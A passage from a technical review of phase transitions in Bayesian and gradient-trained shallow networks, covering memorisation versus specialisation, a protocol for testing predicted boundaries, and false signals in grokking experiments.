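The function g is the nonlinear part of the NNGP kernel, and g(1) − g(q) is the squared error of the posterior mean. The first term of F therefore favours alignment, while the other two measure how few weight settings are aligned. A first-order transition occurs when F has a second minimum as deep as the one at q = 0. This happens at

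p_c = minimum over q of [−q − ln(1 − q)] / ln[(λ + g(1))/(λ + g(1) − g(q))]

The table gives the results for several activations.

| Activation φ | g(1) | Ridge λ = noise variance | Critical parameter ratio | Overlap q just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erf(x/√2) | 0.015 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erf(x/√2) | 0.015 | 0.0001 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Erf(x/√2) | 0.015 | 0.005 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| (x³ − 3x)/√6 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
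| ReLU | 0.091 | 0.1 | 1.20 | Grows from 0 |

For Erf, noise of variance 0.005 raises the threshold by more than half, even though the total output variance is 0.33. This is because only the nonlinear part of the output, which accounts for 0.015 of that variance, can reveal individual hidden units.

The shape of g near zero determines the type of transition. For ReLU, g starts as q²/(4π) and directly opposes the entropic penalty, which starts as q²/2. The minimum at q = 0 becomes unstable at p = 2π(λ + 0.091), and the overlap grows continuously. For Erf and other odd functions, g starts at order q³, so q = 0 remains a local minimum however large p is. A sampler that starts from random weights must therefore always cross a barrier.

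### Three phases and their overlaps

When the student's ridge or prior does not match the teacher, m and q can differ, and a third kind of solution appears.

| Phase | Overlap between students, q_d | Overlap with the teacher, m_d | State of the hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | 0 | 0 | No student unit corresponds to a particular teacher unit |
| Memorisation | Positive | 0 | The training set determines individual units, but they do not match the teacher's |
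| Specialised | Positive | Positive | Each student unit aligns with one teacher unit |

In the memorisation phase, two students sampled from the same posterior agree unit by unit, but neither resembles the teacher. Their agreement must therefore come from the particular training set. Observing it requires training both students on the same examples and matching their hidden units, since the order of the units is arbitrary. The overlaps alone do not show that the student reproduces every label, so the training error must be calculated separately.

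Pérez Ortiz and colleagues illustrate the three solutions with a quadratic activation, ten hidden units, and ridge and weight decay both set to 0.1. Only the permutation-symmetric solution exists up to a parameter ratio of about 0.7. The other two appear near this value, and the specialised one is the most probable at higher ratios.

### The diagram in weight decay and parameter ratio

Their main diagram is for Erf units with label noise of variance 0.0001, in the limit where λ goes to zero at fixed γ. The prior variance is λ/γ, so the prior narrows along with the assumed noise, and the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest regularised loss. The diagram therefore describes a point estimate rather than a Bayesian network with a fixed prior and a small ridge.

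In this limit the sampled students coincide, so q_d equals r_d. A permutation-symmetric student, with q_d = 0, therefore has hidden weights close to zero, apart from a small component that all units share. The inputs to erf are then small enough for it to be nearly linear, so the network acts as a linear model.

With little data, this phase occupies the region above a critical weight decay γ_m. Below γ_m, the memorisation phase takes over as the parameter ratio increases. The specialised phase lies at larger parameter ratios. Its solution first appears as a metastable state and becomes the most probable one only with more data. Beyond that transition, memorisation can remain metastable if the weight decay is small, and training can get stuck in that state.

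Strong weight decay is best below the matched student's threshold, which is 1.10 for this noise level by the formula above. In this range, no student can identify the teacher's units, so the nonlinear part of the target is indistinguishable from noise. A student with strong decay stays linear and does not fit this part, and its error matches the best possible error when data are scarce. A student with weak decay overfits in the strict sense, because it fits the nonlinear part with its individual units and predicts worse as a result.

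Above the threshold, the student can gain much more by aligning with the teacher. Aligned units need weight vectors about as long as the teacher's, which strong decay prevents. The γ that gives the lowest error therefore drops abruptly to a much smaller value, close to the line where specialisation replaces memorisation as the most probable state. With even weaker decay, memorisation is again more probable.

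With a fixed kernel and equal eigenvalues, the best ridge is the same at every sample size. Here the best γ jumps as the sample size grows, because the regularisation should then favour a different solution. Anyone who tunes weight decay on a small dataset and keeps that setting after collecting more data could therefore end up in the wrong phase.

### Simulations with ten hidden units

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, which have 5,000 weights. They started Langevin sampling from random weights and from weights near the teacher's, and averaged 500 samples for a single dataset at each parameter ratio. Over most of the range, at least one of the two starting points gave a test error close to that of a predicted solution, even though the theory assumes many hidden units.

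At a ridge of 0.1 with noiseless labels, ReLU networks specialised continuously and Erf networks discontinuously. Runs that started near the teacher followed the specialised solution from the point where it first exists. Erf runs that started from random weights reached it only at a larger parameter ratio, after it had already become the most probable state.

At very low temperature (λ = 0.0001, with a weight decay of 0.01), a discontinuous transition separated memorisation from specialisation for both activations. Below this transition, both Langevin sampling and plain gradient descent from random weights had the error that the theory predicts for the memorisation phase, even though gradient descent has no noise and does not sample the posterior.

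In these networks, gradient descent reached the specialised solution only near a parameter ratio of 2.3 for ReLU (about 11,500 examples) and 2.5 for Erf (about 12,500). The equilibrium transition comes earlier, and the best possible error is already zero at 5,000 examples. Between these points, a gradient-trained network memorises even though its training data contain enough information to identify the teacher. The researchers suggest that gradient descent is attracted to rare weight settings that the theory does not describe.

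At small parameter ratios, some runs that started near the teacher had a test error below the theoretical minimum, which no learner can beat on average from the data alone. These runs had kept information from their starting point, so they are not evidence of equilibrium.

The same framework covers classification. With a hinge loss, a matched prior and ReLU or Erf units, the student is already specialised whenever n is proportional to Nd. The transition is continuous and occurs with much less data, when n is proportional to d.

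Several assumptions limit where the diagram applies. The readout weights are fixed at the teacher's values, the inputs have no structure, and the student has the teacher's architecture. The calculation takes d to infinity before N, so it describes networks much narrower than their input dimension. It also assumes that copies of the student are interchangeable (replica symmetry), which may fail where runs started from random weights do not reach equilibrium.

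### Width proportional to the input dimension

*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose width N grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The number of weights therefore grows as d², and so does the number of examples. The student's prior and ridge match the teacher's, so the theory gives the lowest error any learner could achieve and cannot show harmful overfitting.

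With few examples per weight, the student learns the target by polynomial degree, much as a fixed kernel does. Let vᵢ be the readout weight of teacher unit i. The linear part depends on the d numbers in Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ*, which the student learns exactly. The quadratic part depends on the matrix

S = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ* wᵢ*ᵀ

which has about d²/2 distinct entries, so the student learns it gradually as n/d² increases. The higher-degree parts act as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or binary (+1 or −1). It is not quite kernel regression, since the student also exploits the distribution of the eigenvalues of S.

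The higher-degree parts involve too many numbers to learn separately, so the student can learn them only by aligning individual units with the teacher's, which it does at the specialisation transition. Barbier and colleagues locate this transition by calculating the average of ln Z for the universal and specialised solutions and finding the smallest n/d² at which the specialised value is at least as large. For odd activations the quadratic part is absent, so the error stays constant up to the transition and then drops.

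For these activations, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that the narrow and wide theories give the same error at every parameter ratio. The Erf and cubic thresholds in the table therefore also apply when N is proportional to d. For an activation with both quadratic and cubic parts, the two theories differ at finite N/d. They nearly coincide at N/d = 1/50, and at any N/d once data are plentiful.

The later paper *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) combines both phases in one formula and tests it on networks with d = 150 and N = 75. For ReLU units with equal readout weights, samplers started at the teacher followed the specialised solution, while those started at random stayed on the universal one. The error of networks trained with Adam, halved for comparison with a posterior mean, was also close to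 the universal prediction. For tanh(2x) units, both kinds of sampler reached the specialised solution, while Adam did worse than a posterior sample.

Barbier and colleagues also found that when Adam or a sampler specialised from random initial weights, the time it needed appeared to grow exponentially with d. For Gaussian readout weights, the evidence on how hard it is to reach specialisation was inconclusive. A known polynomial-time algorithm matches the universal error at every sample size but, by construction, cannot specialise. In large networks, practical training may therefore remain in the kernel-like phase well past the calculated transition.

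The formula is an approximation. For quadratic units with Gaussian weights, it can predict specialisation where exact results show there is none, although its value for the average of ln Z is wrong by less than 1% in those cases.

### When symmetry rules out specialisation

A wide network with a Gaussian prior on its weights can specialise only if its activation contains terms above degree two, whereas a quadratic activation is enough with a binary prior.

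This happens because the output of a quadratic network with equal readout weights, Σᵢ(wᵢ·x)², stays the same if we rotate the hidden units among themselves by replacing each wᵢ with a suitable mixture of all of them. A Gaussian prior assigns these rotated versions equal probability density, so the posterior spreads over all of them and no student unit matches a particular teacher unit. A binary prior rules out almost every rotation because the mixtures are no longer binary.

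Such networks can thus generalise without specialising. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, treat the matrix S as the object to recover, because knowing it is enough to predict every label. With weak regularisation and clean labels, they derive how much data gradient training needs to recover S perfectly. With noisy labels, the test error shows double descent as the sample size grows, so a network that learns features can also have an interpolation peak.

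Ten hidden units can specialise despite this symmetry, as they do near a parameter ratio of 0.7 in the quadratic example of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues. Rotating ten units involves only 45 free parameters, which is negligible beside 5,000 weights, so the choice of rotation hardly affects ln Z. The theory describes one representative rotation, and its predicted error applies to all of them. A sampled student would match the teacher only up to a rotation, so measuring m_d directly could give a value near zero. When N = d/2, the rotations have a quarter as many free parameters as there are weights, which is no longer negligible.

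### Features learned one at a time

When the readout weights are equal, all the hidden units specialise together. When they differ, units with larger weights affect the labels more, and the student learns them from fewer examples. Barbier and colleagues tested a teacher whose readout weights had magnitudes 3/√5 and 1/√5. The student aligned first with the units with larger weights and later with the others.

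*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* gives each teacher unit its own overlap qᵢ. With readout weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the equations are

sᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ² / (λ + ε), with ε = Σᵢ vᵢ² [g(1) − g(qᵢ)]

qᵢ = the value of q that maximises sᵢ g(q) + q + ln(1 − q)

Here sᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio of unit i. The noise includes ε, the remaining error in the whole output, so learning one unit makes the others slightly easier to learn. The expression for qᵢ contains the same competition between information and entropy as F(q).

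For the cubic activation in the table, g(q) = q³, and the best q jumps from 0 to 0.65 when sᵢ reaches 1.46. As n grows, the units cross this threshold in order of |vᵢ|, and the error falls in steps. With N = 100, d = 200, λ = 0.01 and vᵢ proportional to 1/i, solving the equations gives 19 learnable units at n = 10,000 and 65 at n = 40,000. The remaining units act as extra label noise.

These jumps require an activation without a quadratic part. The theory also assumes that different units interfere only weakly, which has not been proved for unequal readout weights. Sampling agreed with the predicted overlaps, but each sampler started with the learnable units already set to the teacher's values. The agreement supports the predicted sizes of the overlaps but does not test the number of learnable units.

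Training with Adam gave more independent support. For a tanh(2x) teacher with the same N, d, noise and readout weights, students with fewer hidden units than the teacher generalised better at n = 40,000 than students of full width. Test error fell as width increased up to a critical value and then rose, as expected if surplus units fit teacher features that the data cannot identify. Extra width would not hurt a correctly specified Bayesian student. Even with plentiful data, Adam left about 5% of the weakest features unlearned.

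### Does the transition vanish at finite width?

Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, found a continuous specialisation transition in ReLU networks at p/λ ≈ 2π when the teacher is much narrower than the input dimension d. When the teacher's width is a finite fraction of d, such as 0.1 or 0.5, the transition disappears and the error falls smoothly. Barbier and colleagues, by contrast, predict a transition for ReLU networks at N/d = 0.5.

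The results for narrow networks agree. Afanah and Rosenow work at high temperature, where λ is much larger than the signal. In that limit, the instability derived above at p = 2π(λ + 0.091) reduces to their value, p/λ = 2π. High temperature is unlikely to explain the disagreement at larger widths, because in the equations for individual units a large λ raises the amount of data needed but does not remove the jumps.

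A more likely explanation is an approximation in their error formula. They expand the error to second order in the overlaps and describe alignment by the sum of squared overlaps between student and teacher units. This sum measures how much of each student vector lies in the space that the teacher's vectors span. Rotating the teacher's vectors within that space does not change the sum, so the approximation introduces the same symmetry that prevents quadratic networks from specialising. It leaves out the terms above degree two, which break the symmetry in the theory of Barbier and colleagues.

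The problem is clearest when the width equals the input dimension. The teacher's vectors then span the whole input space, and the sum takes the same value for perfectly aligned students as for random ones, as Afanah and Rosenow point out. Their predicted error stays at 1/4 − 3/(4π), or about 0.011, however much data there is. This is exactly the variance of the parts of ReLU above degree two, so it is the error of a student that has learned the linear and quadratic parts perfectly and nothing else. The error in the universal phase of Barbier and colleagues would also end up at this value without specialisation.

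Afanah and Rosenow interpret this plateau as the error of effectively random student vectors, but their full second-order formula gives a higher error for such vectors. They drop the squared overlaps between different student units because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But there are about d² such pairs, each with a squared overlap of about 1/d, and including them raises the error of random students from 0.011 to about 0.051.

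The two sets of results therefore do not contradict each other. A theory truncated at second order has no specialisation transition in wide networks with Gaussian weights, and the exact results for quadratic networks agree. For ReLU, the higher-degree terms restore the transition, but they account for only 0.011 of the output variance, so the drop in error at the transition may be hard to see in noisy data.

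## Testing a predicted boundary in real networks

The theories discussed so far predict boundaries in the posterior over weights, but experiments measure networks trained by an algorithm for a limited time. A useful test therefore has to distinguish an error in the theory from a failure of the algorithm. The six steps of the protocol below are ordered so that the prediction is fixed before any results arrive.

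### Step 1: fix the scaling and write down the prediction

Before sampling, an experimenter should record the control parameter, its predicted critical value, the type of transition, and how n, N, d, the ridge and the prior variances will change as the system grows.

The last item matters because most boundaries move if only one quantity changes. For the cubic teacher, the scaling that Rubin and colleagues used keeps the critical ridge at 0.18, but by the same equations, doubling only the width would lower it to about 0.12. Someone looking for a change at 0.18 would then find nothing and might wrongly reject the theory. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues prescribe a different scaling, which multiplies N by b⁴ and divides both σₐ² and the ridge by b² when the prime P grows by a factor b.

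The experiment can confirm a trend but not a boundary if the theory gives only an exponent, or if the uncertainty in the predicted value covers the whole range of the sweep.

### Step 2: sample from random and informed starting weights

Researchers can run the sampler once from random weights and once from weights that already generalise. In a teacher-student experiment, the second run starts close to the teacher's weights. With real data there is no teacher, but the second run can start from the weights of a network trained on many more examples.

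Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows gradients to make long moves, from both kinds of start. Each start tests a different solution of their equations. In related simulations with binary hidden weights and discrete readout weights, they saw specialisation only from informed starts. This supports the existence of the specialised state but does not show that it is the more probable one.

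The sampler has failed if runs from the two starts disagree where the theory predicts a single solution. A test error below the best possible value is also a sign of failure, and it occurred in some of the runs that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues started near the teacher. When the student's prior and ridge match the teacher, a more sensitive check is to compare overlaps, because at equilibrium two sampled students overlap with each other as much as with the teacher. If two chains each keep an overlap of 0.9 with the teacher and are otherwise independent, their overlap with each other is only 0.81. The gap shows that the chains still depend on where they started.

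### Step 3: sweep the control parameter both ways

The next test is to change the control parameter in small steps, starting each run from the final weights of the previous one, and then reverse direction. A sweep in the ridge requires changing the noise and both decay rates together. A sweep in n involves adding examples and then removing them. Near a first-order transition, the upward and downward curves should form a hysteresis loop.

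*Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, gives a simple example in which one erf unit learns from another. The student's weights can settle at an ordinary length or become very long. Both states are stable when n/(λd) is between about 12 and 21.6, and the short-weight state becomes the more probable one near 15. In their simulations, with d = 100 and λ = 5, the stable range is 6,000 to 10,800 examples and the crossing is near 7,500. Solving their equations at the crossing gives a squared weight length of about 2.6 times the teacher's in the short-weight state and over 300 times in the long-weight state. The probability density at the barrier between the states is about e⁻¹⁷ times that in either state, so runs of 10,000 steps stayed in the state where they began. Stronger weight decay removes the transition.

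A hysteresis loop does not show exactly where the transition is. For the polynomial F(m) = g m²/2 − m³ + m⁴/4 from the first section, the transition is at g = 2. If S = 100 and a chain needs about exp(S × barrier height) steps to escape from a minimum, then with a million steps at each value of g, the downward sweep jumps near g = 1.71 and the upward sweep near 2.08. The middle of this loop is at about 1.9.

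Finding where the two states are equally probable requires the difference in ln Z between them, where Z is the normalising constant. At a fixed prior, the derivative of −ln Z with respect to 1/λ is the average loss, which the sampler measures. If strong weight decay removes the transition, as it does for Ahr and colleagues, one can integrate from one state to the other without a jump by following a path around the end of the transition line. Where the weight decay changes along this path, the integrand is half the average squared length of the weights.

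Slow sampling can also produce a loop when there is only one state, so the sweep should be repeated at different speeds. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) does this for restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over their inputs. The experiment raises an external field, reverses it and returns it to zero, with 10, 100 or 1,000 sampling steps at each value. If the loop closes at slower speeds, and the time it takes to close does not grow with system size, the evidence for a first-order transition is weak. If there is no loop, the change may be a second-order transition or a crossover, or the barrier may be too low to hold the sampler.

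### Step 4: enlarge the system

Repeating the experiment at several sizes, using the scaling from step 1, helps distinguish a true transition from a crossover. At a true transition the change keeps getting steeper as size increases, while at a crossover it stops steepening once the random scatter is small. If the position of the change drifts steadily with size, the scaling is wrong or the sizes are still too small.

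For a second-order transition with an order parameter m that is symmetric around zero, a convenient statistic is the Binder cumulant

B = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The Binder cumulant B is 0 when the order parameter m has a Gaussian distribution around zero and 2/3 when m takes only two opposite values. Curves of B for different network sizes cross near the transition. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) cites a study by Bi and colleagues that applied this method to grokking. For a first-order transition, a histogram of m is more direct, because the valley between its peaks should deepen as network size increases.

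The useful range of system sizes can be narrow, because small systems blur a first-order transition and the sampler gets stuck in large ones. In the cubic-teacher experiment, the barrier is about 0.010d. The density at the top of the barrier falls to 1% of the density at the minima when d is about 440, which requires roughly 6,000 hidden units and 26,000 examples. Much beyond that size, a sampler would rarely cross the barrier.

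### Step 5: measure the order parameter

Test error alone cannot identify a phase, because it can peak while the hidden units stay the same and may barely change when wide ReLU networks specialise. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues therefore compared both measured overlaps and errors with their theory's predictions.

Without a teacher, one can train two students on the same examples and two on separate datasets from the same source, then match and compare the hidden units within each pair. In the memorisation phase, only the students that share a training set should agree, while in the specialised phase students trained on separate data should agree too. If two such students each have an overlap m with the underlying rule and are otherwise independent, their overlap with each other is m².

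Matching units produces some overlap by chance. With d = 150 and N = 700, the best match for a random unit among 700 others has an overlap of about 0.26. The measured overlap must therefore exceed the value the same procedure gives for unrelated networks. If the error changes but the overlaps stay at this chance level, the boundary is not a specialisation boundary.

### Step 6: compare with a fixed kernel

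The final step is to run regression with the NNGP kernel on the same data, once with the ridge the theory prescribes and once with a ridge tuned by cross-validation. If the tuned regression changes at the same place and by the same amount as the network, feature learning is not needed to explain the change.

The kernel must not depend on the labels, because any predictor f counts as a kernel method if one may choose the kernel f(x)f(x′) after training, as Mohamadi, Li and colleagues point out in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024). Agreement with a kernel also doesn't rule out feature learning. In *Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel* (2025), El Harzli and Cuenca Grau derive a modified NNGP kernel whose regression has the same mean and variance as the Bayesian network, both when n grows in proportion to N and when it grows in proportion to Nd, so a network can match this kernel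 and still learn features. They also find that simply rescaling the NNGP kernel is inaccurate in the second case.

The network should be tested against a strong baseline. Barbier and colleagues compared a network with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and about 11,000 weights to a model with 33,750 fixed random features and a tuned ridge penalty. With enough data, the network still had lower error when sampling started from an informed initialisation, so a lack of parameters does not explain the kernel-like model's disadvantage.

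### False signal: a sampler that has not equilibrated

Running a sampler for longer is a weak test of convergence near a first-order transition, though a common one. In the polynomial example, ten million steps at each value of g would move the downward jump only from 1.71 to 1.78. The result would look nearly converged, although the true transition is at 2.

Agreement between different samplers has the same weakness if they all start on the same side of the barrier, as the long plateaus in the deep ReLU networks of Baglioni and colleagues show. Measuring how the escape time depends on size is more informative. Barbier and colleagues did this for the Adam optimiser, tuning the batch size separately for each input dimension d and training until the test loss fell below that of the unspecialised solution. The time seemed to grow exponentially with d, which suggests a barrier. If it had been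 independent of size, a slow direction in weight space would have been a more likely explanation.

### False signal: a transition in an approximate posterior

Many Bayesian neural networks use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The most common family treats the weights as independent Gaussians. This approximation can have transitions that the exact posterior lacks.

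Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) prove this for linear networks with one hidden layer in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*. They keep n and d fixed while N grows, and assume uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1. The exact posterior approaches ordinary Bayesian linear regression, which changes smoothly with the ridge. The variational posterior instead returns to the prior, regardless of the data.

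A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to the power 1/T with T below 1, which is the same as using a ridge of Tλ. Zhang and Randrianarisoa set T = τ/Nᶜ and found separate thresholds for the mean and the variance. The threshold for the mean is

τ* = n|R|/(λ√d)

where R is the vector of least-squares coefficients.

| Temperature exponent c | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
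| Below 1/2, or 1/2 with τ ≥ τ* | Zero, as in the prior | Prior value |
| 1/2 with τ < τ* | Least-squares prediction times 1 − τ/τ* | Prior value |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least-squares prediction | Prior value |
| 1 | Least-squares prediction | Between zero and the prior value, depending on τ |
| Above 1 | Least-squares prediction | Zero |

One value of τ gives the correct NNGP mean at c = 1/2, and another gives the correct variance at c = 1, but no schedule of this form gives both.

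The independence assumption causes this. In the exact posterior, each unit's input and output weights are slightly correlated, and these small correlations add up to the prediction. The variational family excludes such correlations, so at least one unit needs nonzero average weights. The penalty is smallest when exactly one unit has them. If that unit's contribution to the coefficients has length ℓ, the penalty grows by Tℓ√(dN), while the fit improves by at most nℓ|R|/λ. Comparing these two amounts gives the threshold.

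For example, let n = 40, d = 2, λ = 20 and |R| = 3. Without tempering, the variational mean is zero in any network with more than 18 hidden units. The exact posterior mean in the wide limit is half the least-squares prediction.

In a wide network, the variational mean becomes nonzero when the ridge falls below n|R|/√(dN). Someone sweeping the ridge with variational software could easily mistake this for a boundary between failing and learning, because the critical ridge for the cubic teacher, n√(σₐ²/(u dN)) with u near 30, depends explicitly on n, d and N in the same way. A histogram would also show one hidden unit separated from the others, which resembles specialisation. Repeating a few points with a sampler would reveal the artefact.

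Results at finite width can also be misleading about the infinite-width limit. Zhang and Randrianarisoa computed the variational posterior for widths from 16 to 2²⁸ (about 268 million). At c = 0.95, the variance fell to 0.29 near a width of 1,000, then rose to 0.356 at the largest width, still well below its limit of 0.5.

### False signal: slow optimisation

Delayed generalisation during training can occur without a phase transition, although it resembles one. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression trained by gradient descent. The loss there is convex, so there is only one minimum and no metastable state.

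Suppose the model has more weights than examples and starts from random weights of variance ν². Under gradient descent with step size η and weight decay γ, the part of the weight vector that affects the training outputs converges quickly, so the model soon fits the labels. The other part gets no gradient from the data, so it shrinks only through weight decay, by a factor of 1 − ηγ per step. Until it has shrunk, it adds random errors to predictions on new inputs.

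The delay is therefore proportional to 1/γ when the decay is weak. Xu and colleagues give explicit bounds for Gaussian features. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, ν² = 1, η = 1, γ = 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01, the training error falls below the threshold within about 1,500 steps, using the standard random-matrix estimate for the smallest eigenvalue. The test error stays above the threshold for at least 12,000 steps, or 120,000 if γ is ten times smaller. The test error declines smoothly and exponentially, but the drop looks abrupt on the logarithmic time axis common in plots of grokking.

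The times measured in their simulations followed these bounds closely. Two-layer ReLU networks trained towards a target of zero showed qualitatively the same dependence on weight decay and other settings. The proof requires noiseless labels that the model can express exactly.

Two checks distinguish a delay caused by weight decay from escape over a barrier. The weight-decay delay is proportional to 1/γ and barely changes with the number of weights, while the time to cross a barrier should grow exponentially with system size. A network started from generalising weights should also stay there if generalisation was only slow to appear.

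### Modular addition: from a fixed kernel to learned features

In modular addition, the delay in generalisation involves a change in the features. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method that treats all the numbers alike cannot generalise unless it is trained on a constant fraction of all possible examples. A wide network behaves like such a method early in training, when its neural tangent kernel has hardly changed. That kernel can already fit the training set.

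Weak regularisation eventually moves the network away from this kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that networks whose largest weight is small enough can classify sums modulo p after seeing a fraction of order p^(−1/3) of the p² possible pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the tangent kernel changed little until the network fitted the training data, then changed substantially.

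Smaller initial weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed progress on both. An equilibrium posterior does not depend on the initial weights, so the length of this delay cannot be an equilibrium property. The result is compatible with the equilibrium transition that Rubin and colleagues calculated for a related network, because their calculation does not concern training time.

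### What a hyperparameter scan can confirm

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, scanned 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For these, the fitted number of steps was

T ∝ N^(−0.27) δ^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) γ^(−0.64)

where δ is the fraction of all possible examples in the training set. Doubling this fraction reduces the time about fourfold, while doubling the width reduces it by only a factor of 1.2. The formula explains 73% of the variance in log T, or 82% after adding interactions between the settings and a term for the task. If the delay came only from the shrinking of unused weights, as in ridge regression, the exponents of η and γ would both be −1.

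Kataria also reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay near 1.0. Nearly all runs at or above this value generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below the boundary. A simpler explanation is that some runs reached the time limit before they could generalise. By the fitted formula, lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.1 multiplies T by 4.4, so a run that needs more than 34,000 steps at 1.0 would not generalise within the limit at 0.1. The scan used only four values of weight decay, about a factor of three apart, and one random seed per configuration. Repeated runs of ten configurations typically varied by 8%, but those of one configuration near the boundary varied by 18%.

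Verma's threshold for transformers on modular arithmetic is 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.020), about one-sixtieth of Kataria's, although both used the AdamW optimiser. Verma presents it as a threshold for a fixed training length, and it varies with architecture, reaching 0.051 for a network without attention. Above the threshold, the time to generalise falls as γ^(−0.76). Doubling the training length would not move an equilibrium boundary, but if the threshold only reflects training length, doubling should lower it by a factor of about 2.5, or about 3 with Kataria's exponent.

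Such scans can show whether ordinary training generalises within a given budget and which settings matter most. They can therefore refute a Bayesian boundary used to predict how trained networks behave, but they cannot confirm it as a property of the posterior, because AdamW does not sample a posterior. Its weight decay also does not translate into a ridge or a prior variance, because AdamW rescales the gradients but not the decay.

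Adding a downward sweep of dataset size would make the scans more relevant. Varma and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network that has generalised can stop generalising after further training on a smaller dataset, which they called ungrokking. This reversal is hard to attribute to slow convergence, since the network had already found the generalising solution.

### How closely gradient training matches posterior sampling

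Gradient descent produces an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior when it trains a linear model with more weights than examples on noiseless labels, without weight decay and from Gaussian initial weights. It fixes the part of the weights that the data determine and leaves the rest at its random initial value. The posterior has zero ridge, and its prior is the distribution of the initial weights. In the example of Xu and colleagues, the weights on the overfitting plateau are thus close to a posterior sample with too wide a prior, and weight decay later replaces that prior with a narrower one. They describe grokking in their model as a transition from a misspecified to a well-specified prior.

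For nonlinear networks, the evidence is empirical. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that gradient descent and Langevin sampling agreed in the memorisation phase, though they ran gradient descent only once at each sample size. They connect this agreement with earlier work suggesting that stochastic gradient descent finds solutions with probabilities close to those of the posterior. The softmax-attention experiments of Lavie and colleagues provide similar evidence.

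The agreement is poorer across a first-order boundary, where gradient-trained networks specialised late or not at all in experiments by Pérez Ortiz and colleagues and by Barbier and colleagues. Whether practical training can reach specialisation in wide networks depends on the target, particularly on whether its readout weights are discrete. Training the readout weights as well changed Adam's path but not this conclusion. In these experiments, the equilibrium boundary was closer to a minimum data requirement than to a prediction of when a gradient-trained network would generalise.
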